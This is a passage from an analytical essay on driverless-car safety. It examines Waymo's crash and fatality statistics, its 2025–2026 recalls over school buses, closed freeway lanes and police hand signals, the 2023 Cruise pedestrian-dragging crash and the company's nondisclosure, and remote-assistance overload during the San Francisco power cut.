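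The comparison covers surface streets only, because Waymo has driven few freeway miles so far. Multiplying the published rates by all 271.3 million miles gives the 841 avoided injury crashes, so Waymo either left freeway miles out of the total or compared them with a benchmark for surface streets. The second would make its cars look slightly safer, since freeways have fewer crashes per mile. Either way, the record isn't evidence that Waymos are safer than people on freeways. It also doesn't cover heavy snow, which the five areas rarely get, or the newer cities where Waymo has begun service. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day either, although people crash more often late at night.

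Finally, the crash record reflects the work of Waymo's remote staff as well as its cars. A car can request information from a remote worker when a scene is confusing. Waymo considers this part of the design and credits it with helping the service grow safely. Who solved the problem makes no difference to a passenger, but it matters a great deal when judging how well the software alone handles rare situations, because that is when the cars request help.

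### Deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. The first death was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a Tesla traveling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light.

The second was in Tempe, near Phoenix, on September 14, 2025 (Boing Boing, 2025). According to Waymo's account to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner. The rider fell into the road, where a passing car ran over him and drove away.

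In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw the person into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). Waymo's data does not cover Dallas or that month.

The deaths in San Francisco and Tempe meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they should be two of the three. That would make Tempe the only serious crash in the Phoenix area. Yet in June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in nearby Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Either the police rated the injuries as less severe, or Waymo hadn't yet received the police record and so listed the severity as unknown. Counting this crash would lower the overall reduction from 95% to 93%.

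Two deaths in 271.3 million miles are too few to show that Waymos are less likely than people to be in a fatal crash. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody, and it uses a national death rate. The IIHS figures allow a closer comparison. In Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six drivers would be in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet no better than people would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

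Even this is a rough test, because it doesn't adjust for the streets Waymo uses. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reproduces Waymo research in which drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. If the expected number for Waymo's streets were four instead of six, an ordinary fleet would do as well as Waymo 24% of the time. If it were eight, the chance would be about 1%.

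Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to report a separate result on deaths, and says it will publish one when it has. For now, it cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that Waymos would avoid many of the mistakes that kill people now. The study can't reveal mistakes that only a Waymo would make, because every crash in the sample began with a human mistake.

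A long record also can't rule out a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. By the 3/r rule, something that has never occurred in 271 million miles could occur as often as once every 90 million miles on average. In June 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, such an event could happen about twice a year.

### Other robotaxi fleets

Nobody can make the same comparison for Tesla or Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, because US law requires them to report crashes but not miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS found ten Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, though some of those cars may have had a safety driver aboard. Without knowing how far Zoox's cars drove, nobody can tell whether ten crashes is a good record.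 The US reporting requirement doesn't apply to the robotaxis that Chinese companies run in China, so neither IIHS nor Jang could include them.

Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares the share of crashes that are of each type. A far smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes involved a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. But a fleet that had every type of crash ten times as often would have the same shares. Waymo also accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample, so the findings provide little evidence about its competitors.

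### Wrong behavior without a crash

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is fair, but it leaves out harm a car does by being in the wrong place. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, and a deputy constable had to climb in and drive it away. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

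A fleet can therefore have very few severe crashes and still behave wrongly in rare situations. If the Dallas car had blocked a road in one of the five areas, its trip would have added a few crash-free miles to the safety data, even if someone had died because of the delay.

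## School buses, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's crash record leaves out most of the mistakes its cars make without hitting anything, but its recalls make some of them public. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company issued software recalls over school buses, closed freeway lanes, and intersections where police direct traffic by hand. A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, which is usually fixed with an update rather than a trip to a workshop. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the school bus recall "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road", but Waymo had finished updating all of them three weeks before it filed the notice.

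Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye believe engineers can list rare failures and fix them one class at a time, while Koopman expects the list never to end. Waymo's recalls show how such fixes go in practice. School buses should have been the easiest case, because they look similar and drivers everywhere learn the rule about them.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

In Texas, a driver approaching a stopped school bus that is showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. After video of it reached the news, NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, citing media reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

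Waymo explained the cause in a December filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature didn't cause this problem until a software version dated August 20, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car that was stopping or had already stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road while the bus was still showing its signals.

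The car must have detected the school bus, because it moved out of the bus's way. Training the software on more pictures of school buses would therefore have done little to prevent this mistake. The software had two sensible rules, to stay stopped for a bus and to avoid blocking one, and it wrongly gave priority to the second. This is the same kind of edge case as the worker holding a stop sign, where every object in the scene is familiar.

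The failure also came from an update, which replaced a prediction method the fleet had used for years. The fleet's good behavior around school buses under the old method did not carry over to the new one, which is the practical reason for restarting the mileage count with each version.

Waymo found the fault fairly quickly. Its own monitoring picked up the earliest known case, on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers noticed such cases becoming more frequent, traced the cause and wrote a fix. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send the fix out without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions.

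### Austin after the update

The Austin school district could check the repair because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on November 5 that the updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on November 20 that five more violations had occurred since November 5. The district had documented 19 in all by then. Some cars were still running the old software until November 17, so the five violations don't prove that the new version failed.

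The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, said that Waymo "disagreed" with the demand. When Waymo announced the recall in early December, it said it believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

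Also in early December, Hafezizadeh offered to let Waymo use the district's buses and parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the tests lasted four hours. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterward.

The district's count of violations rose from 19 on November 20 to 24 by the middle of January. Press reports from that month also give 20 and 23, partly because they appeared on different dates. Unless the district was still finding old cases in its video, at least five violations happened after every car had the update. The district recorded about one and a half violations per school week before November 20 and about one per week afterward. That may be a small improvement, but chance could easily explain it.

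In four hours in a parking lot, Waymo's engineers could learn how the lights and stop arms differ between makes of bus, but they could not observe much of what surrounds a bus on a busy street, such as impatient drivers, children running late and oncoming traffic. Even with targeted data, Zheng and colleagues cut errors by at most a third.

No recording of school buses could have fixed the cause of one of the January violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, described the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, a bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three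 other vehicles then drove past the bus on its own side of the road.

The Waymo used remote assistance, in which a remote worker answers a question while the car still controls its own movement. It sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a worker in Novi, Michigan. Another vehicle passed the bus, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo set off again and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet named a probable cause.

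Here the car stopped correctly and left only after a person gave it the wrong answer. The November update concerned the rule about priority vehicles, so it could not have helped. Driverless cars pass stopped school buses for at least two reasons, and fixing one will not prevent the failures caused by the other. Asking people for help also adds their errors to the car's. If remote workers received this question 1,000 times in a school year and answered correctly 99% of the time, cars would drive past a stopped bus about ten times.

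### Whether the school bus repair worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy for an earlier recall was good enough. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the school bus incidents the agency had found took place after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. NHTSA wants to find out what caused those later incidents. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

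The statement that most incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence against the repair than it seems, because much more time passed after it than before. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine school weeks before November 17, 2025, and roughly 36 more had passed by the date of the query. If the repair had done nothing, about 80% of the incidents would have come afterward. If it had halved the weekly number, the share would still have been about 67%. Only a cut of more than three-quarters would have brought the share below half. NHTSA's incidents may cover a shorter period, which would make the majority more worrying, but growth in the fleet would make it less so.

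The total number of incidents would settle much of this, but NHTSA treats it as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a small blog that went through the agency's document. The document lists eight citations from the Austin school district, although the district reported 19 violations in 2025 alone. The blog could not explain the difference.

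Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. If that is complete, it is good evidence of improvement. Waymo's cars received 12 citations in the seven weeks that ended in mid-November 2025. At that rate, they would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query, so zero is far too few to be luck. Better driving might not be the reason, however. For example, the cars may now avoid streets where buses stop, or fewer violations may end in a ticket.

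Waymo probably did largely fix the problem, but not until about March. That was some six months after the first known case, even though Waymo's engineers had explained the failure within weeks and school buses are bright yellow with flashing lights. Austin's cameras also made this failure unusually easy to follow up. In a city without them, the evidence would have come mainly from Waymo's own monitoring and from anyone who happened to be filming.

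### How often people pass school buses

Before Waymo decided on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Hafezizadeh said that Austin used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now records a little over 7,000, which he attributes to fewer repeat offenders. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymos.

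Raw counts make Waymo look better than it should, because very few of the vehicles on Austin's streets are Waymos. At a rate of 7,000 a year, human drivers would have illegally passed school buses about 3,500 times by mid-January, when about half the school year was over. Waymo's 24 violations are about 0.7% of that number. Its cars did as well as the average driver only if they made up at least 0.7% of the traffic around school buses.

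Nobody has published Waymo's share of the driving in Austin, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose that Waymo had 300 cars there, that each drove five times as far as a private car, and that people used 700,000 private cars. Waymo would then have done about 0.2% of the driving and committed 0.7% of the violations, so its cars would have illegally passed school buses about three times as often per mile as people did. The two rates would be equal if Waymo had nearly 1,000 cars in Austin, or about a third of its national fleet. Waymo was therefore probably worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses in the fall of 2025, although it was much better at avoiding injuries that year.

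Under the same guess, Waymo's record since March looks good. A fleet of that size with average human drivers would have committed about eight violations in Austin over 20 school weeks, while Waymo reports no citations there or anywhere else.

Waymo also replies that its cars did no harm. In its recall filing, the company notes that no collisions occurred and that the sensors for detecting people kept working while the cars drove past. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) also quotes the company's claim to have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". Working sensors are an advantage over a driver distracted by a phone, but they can't see through the bus to a child about to run out from in front of it, which is why the law requires drivers to wait.

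The lack of collisions shows very little either way. If 1% of Austin's 7,000 yearly violations ended in a collision, the district would have about 70 collisions a year. The true figure is presumably much lower, so we would expect human drivers to get through 24 violations without hitting anyone too. With school buses, the severity of failures matters far more than their frequency, and a few dozen failures without a collision can't measure severity.

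A fine changes the habits of one driver, while a software update can improve or worsen the driving of every Waymo. The August 2025 release introduced the same fault into thousands of cars within weeks.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo repaired its cars' freeway driving several times in 2026, but after each repair the cars drove into closed lanes again. The early entries in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote. The later ones come from recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

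| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes or work zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, updated them and began to return on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Sent out another update on November 6 |
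| November 9 | 3 | Left freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars, with no final remedy yet |

In Phoenix, the cars missed signs for closed ramps and drove into planned road works. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo said the cars may have either failed to recognize the work zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school bus fault, in which a sensible rule overrode a more important one.

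This could alarm passengers. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose Waymo sped through a construction zone with police chasing it.

The June update was broader than the school bus fix. It improved the recognition of work zones and ranked them above other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be in one. Slowing down doesn't keep a car out of a closed lane, but it makes a collision with a worker less likely and less severe. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more ways for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closed lane. A company that expects some failures to continue should make them less severe in this way, and household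 robots will need the same approach.

After Waymo returned to freeways, the recall documents list no further failures for 14 weeks, then 11 in under six weeks. The update may have worked on the kinds of closure it was built for until the cars encountered other kinds, or the cars may have encountered few closures over the summer. The recall documents can't settle which explanation is right because they count only failures, not the closures the fleet passed correctly.

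"Closed freeway lane" covers a much wider range of scenes than "school bus with its stop arm out". Road crews close lanes at any hour with cones, barrels, signs, arrows or parked trucks, and they move the boundary as the work goes on. Whether engineers can train away a known type of failure depends partly on how varied it is. If it includes thousands of different rare scenes, each fix may work for only some of them.

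The entries were also clustered, with five of the 24 on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Human drivers don't all misread a confusing set of cones in the same way, but when every car runs the same software and one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. The 24 entries therefore contain less information than 24 independent mistakes would. Waymo reports that the 11 fall entries caused no collisions or injuries. Even if those entries had been independent, that record would be compatible with a collision in as many as one entry in four.

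The freeway record suggests that wider service can expose old failures as cars drive more in a new setting. The June recall covered software going back to March 2022, but its earliest dated entry is from April 2026. The weakness had apparently existed for four years, while the cars drove too little on freeways for it to show. The school bus problem, by contrast, was created by an update and appeared on streets that Waymo already knew. The freeway problem also extends to the newer cars, since the November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system.

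### California's freeway ban

On November 6, Waymo sent out an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice Wilkins quotes. Judging by that wording, the update was meant at least partly to keep cars away from closures, not just to improve how they handled them. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

Soon after, a Waymo tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car that was running a traffic break. In a traffic break, an officer drives slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, usually so that somebody can clear the road ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Department spokesman Jonathan Groveman said that repeated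 entries into active work zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in the rest of the country on November 18.

The next day, Waymo filed the new recall. It covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet. (At least one press report gave 3,871, the figure from June.) Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November, so for now the cars are staying off freeways.

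This narrows the operating domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and tasks in which a system is allowed to work. It is the only measure so far that is sure to stop the failure, since a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo has also done this for flooded roads, the subject of an earlier recall. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

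Restricting where the cars drive has drawbacks, including some for safety. Moving a trip from a freeway to surface streets protects road workers, but it may put the passenger and other people at more risk because crashes are more common there. The fleet also stops gaining driverless experience with the situation it needs to master. Waymo can test its next remedy in simulation, or with a person at the wheel where the rules allow, but it will find out whether the remedy works only when the driverless cars return to freeways. In the spring, it restricted freeway driving, then let the cars return with improvements, and had seven new entries in a single day.

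The Austin district's demand would also have narrowed the domain, but by time of day instead of location. It would have taken Waymos off the road for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Some of their passengers would have traveled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. By the rough estimate above, human drivers were doing so less often per mile than Waymos were at the time, so the restriction would have made children somewhat safer. If Waymo's record since March is as good as the company reports, the same restriction today might make them less safe.

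### Police hand signals

The other recall of November 19 covers the same 4,488 cars and concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Rivers, Waymos had failed to stay stopped when police signaled them to. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for this problem.

An officer directing traffic overrides the lights, signs and lane markings, so a car has to ignore rules it should follow almost everywhere else. It also has to work out who each signal is for, because the same officer may raise a palm to stop one lane and seconds later wave another through. After stopping one line of cars, an officer usually turns away to another, and drivers know to keep waiting. A system that reacts mainly to what it can see at each moment might treat the turned back as the end of the instruction.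 That would explain a car that stops and then sets off again, although the cause could equally be a rule given the wrong priority, as it was with school buses.

Waymo has already updated the cars, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the problem is fixed. It had also updated every car before it filed the school bus recall, and violations continued for months. Better evidence would be a long series of encounters in which the cars obeyed officers, along with a count of all the officers they met.

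Waymo described both recalls as "standard steps" in improving its technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments", and pointed again to its low overall crash rate. Filing a recall before anyone is hurt is what a company should do. Waymo also conceded that a growing service meets harder situations. The school bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 cars, compared with 4,488 in November 2026, though the later total includes a newer generation. Even with no new cities, a fleet nearly 50% larger would encounter an officer in the road nearly 50% more often.

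Restricting where and when the cars drive won't help much with police hand signals. A company can look up freeways, school hours and storm forecasts in advance, but police take over an intersection because of a crash, a fire or a broken traffic light, often within minutes and without telling fleet operators. Waymo therefore has to make its cars either read the signals correctly or recognize that they can't and wait for help, possibly in the middle of the intersection the officer is trying to clear.

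## When stopping is not safe: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco power cut of 2025

A driverless car has two protections against situations its software can't handle. One is a fallback stop, in which the car brakes or pulls over because it can't continue safely. The other is remote assistance, which the Waymo in Austin used when it sent a worker a question about a school bus. Under guidance from AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, a car that meets something beyond its design stops in a "minimal risk condition" and can request advice from a remote worker. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this condition is only a stable stop and may not be the least risky option, despite its name.

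Both protections have failed in San Francisco. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then moved again when it should have stayed where it was. In December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and failed to drive on.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the crash from the car's data. Cruise published the analysis, with many passages blacked out, alongside a law firm's investigation in its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The timings below come from Exponent's analysis and from Koopman, who combined Exponent's timeline with the law firm's.

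At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove toward the crosswalk on the far side, where a woman began to cross against the signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman stepped into the crosswalk. The robotaxi kept accelerating because its software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time. |
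| −4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour without braking. The robotaxi was traveling at 17.6 in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi was then about 21.5 feet from the point where it hit her. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sent commands to brake and steer right. |
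| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel then ran over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped. |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car. |
| 5.8 | The software detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and began another stop. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi came to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop. |

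The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise's software chose between several responses to a collision, depending partly on where the impact was. After a more severe collision, such as a frontal impact with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put. After a less severe one, it pulled over out of traffic. The software worked out the location of the impact from the object's last tracked position. But the woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and chose to pull over.

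The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the car's position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though it had misjudged the collision.

Recognizing the woman as a person would not have changed the car's response, because Cruise's software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The software misjudged where she was. Better tracking might have prevented that error, but a rule against moving after hitting a possible pedestrian would have protected her even when the tracking and the map were both wrong.

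The car never detected that someone was trapped underneath. It eventually stopped because of the odd wheel rotation, and could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Exponent also wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

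That last statement is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the robotaxi would have avoided the impact by braking 0.78 seconds before it. The Nissan had hit her about 2.1 seconds before that braking point, so a robotaxi that began braking within two seconds of a collision in the next lane would have stopped in time. Koopman argues that seeing a pedestrian get hit a few feet away should have been a warning. He also objects that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

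The car's behavior after the impact is less debatable. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems in November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. If the estimate is right, a fleet with the same fault would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a collision. A fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, would have one every two and a half weeks to six months on average if it had the same fault.

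The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was one, but an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car will behave with a person trapped underneath it. Cruise kept driverless cars on the road for three more weeks. It eventually issued an update that it said would have kept the car stationary.

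### What Cruise left out

The engineering fault had been in Cruise's software since October 2021. Other people were responsible for the failure to disclose what happened, which began the morning after the crash.

At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved forward after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed regulators that day. The staff giving the briefings planned to play a full video and answer questions. In several meetings, poor internet connections interrupted the video, and the staff didn't bring up the dragging. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA one day and nine days after the crash also left it out. The company kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior staff had learned otherwise.

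Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and met other conditions. Cruise had already agreed, under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations.

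California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, accusing the company of withholding the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors later left the robotaxi business, and Cruise ceased operations. iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* traces this decline to the crash.

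Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, forced Cruise to take its cars off the road. He is probably right, given the text of the suspension order. But full disclosure on October 3 would not have fixed the software. Until the company grounded or updated the fleet, another Cruise car that hit somebody lying in the road could have done the same thing. With disclosure, regulators could have demanded a grounding or an update three weeks earlier.

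### Dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Some Waymos stopped before dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo explained the cause in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, too many requests arrived at once, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

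Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It says it did so as city officials were asking residents to stay off the roads. Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called a Waymo chief executive directly that day to have the cars removed immediately, after hearing that they were worsening traffic and obstructing emergency vehicles (The San Francisco Standard (2025)).

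The 7,000 crossings show that the software could usually handle traffic lights that had lost power. Waymo didn't publish how many cars stalled or for how long, so the failure rate can't be calculated from the crossings alone. One stalled car for every 100 successful crossings would have meant about 70 blockages in a city that was already gridlocked.

### Why average staffing fails in a surge

Suppose a company has ten remote workers who each take one minute to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer ten a minute. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute at random. By standard queueing formulas, only about 4% of cars have to wait, and those wait 12 seconds on average. The company seems to have twice as many workers as it needs.

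Then the power fails, and for half an hour 20 requests arrive every minute. The workers still answer ten, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 30 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait half an hour. Even if requests immediately fall back to five a minute, the queue shrinks by only five cars a minute and takes another hour to clear.

The surge would barely show up in the monthly figures, because it adds only 450 requests to a normal total of about 216,000, an increase of 0.2%. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. If cars requested help independently, 20 requests would arrive in the same minute about once every five and a half years, and 30 such minutes in a row would practically never occur. This clustering creates a problem for staffing like the one in the crash statistics, where similar software makes failures cluster.

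Hiring more people would be expensive. Keeping up with the surge would take at least 20 workers, who would be idle three-quarters of the time on ordinary days. After half an hour, five extra workers would still leave a queue of 150 cars and a ten-minute wait. Stalled cars may also lead to more requests if other robotaxis need help getting around them.

Reducing the number of requests is more promising, and this is mainly what Waymo did. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". When a traffic light looks dark, the cameras may have failed to see it properly. But if the car has information that the whole neighborhood has lost power, the light is much more likely to be out, and a remote check adds little. Waymo also said it would revise its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters.

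The update deals with one cause of a surge. A flood, a large evacuation or a faulty software release could also cause one, and the cars would have no such information about it.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if it meets four conditions. The car has to recognize when it needs help. The remote worker has to understand the scene, including what led up to it. The worker also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Finally, the company has to limit the harm from workers' mistakes, since the car usually can't detect them.

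Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that Cruise's car sent a crash alert to its remote center but started pulling over without waiting for a reply. Pulling over would have been the correct response if the software's diagnosis had been right. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem during the power cut, when many of their questions were probably unnecessary. Making cars ask for help more readily will prevent some mistakes like Cruise's, but it will also lengthen the queue for remote help when many cars are in trouble.

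In the Cruise crash, the scene was hard to understand because the first clip sent to the remote center was three seconds long and showed only the collision. The workers soon had live video and sound, and one later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". Even so, Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor, based on the remote center's description. A bystander called the emergency services, and nobody from Cruise appears to have done so. During the power cut, each dark intersection was probably easy to understand, but a worker looking through one car's cameras couldn't see how far the outage spread.

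Time was the biggest problem in both events. Cruise's car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, and the dragging ended seven seconds later. No remote worker could have understood what was happening and stopped the car that quickly. During the 2025 power cut, the cars waited for help, but the queue made the wait too long.

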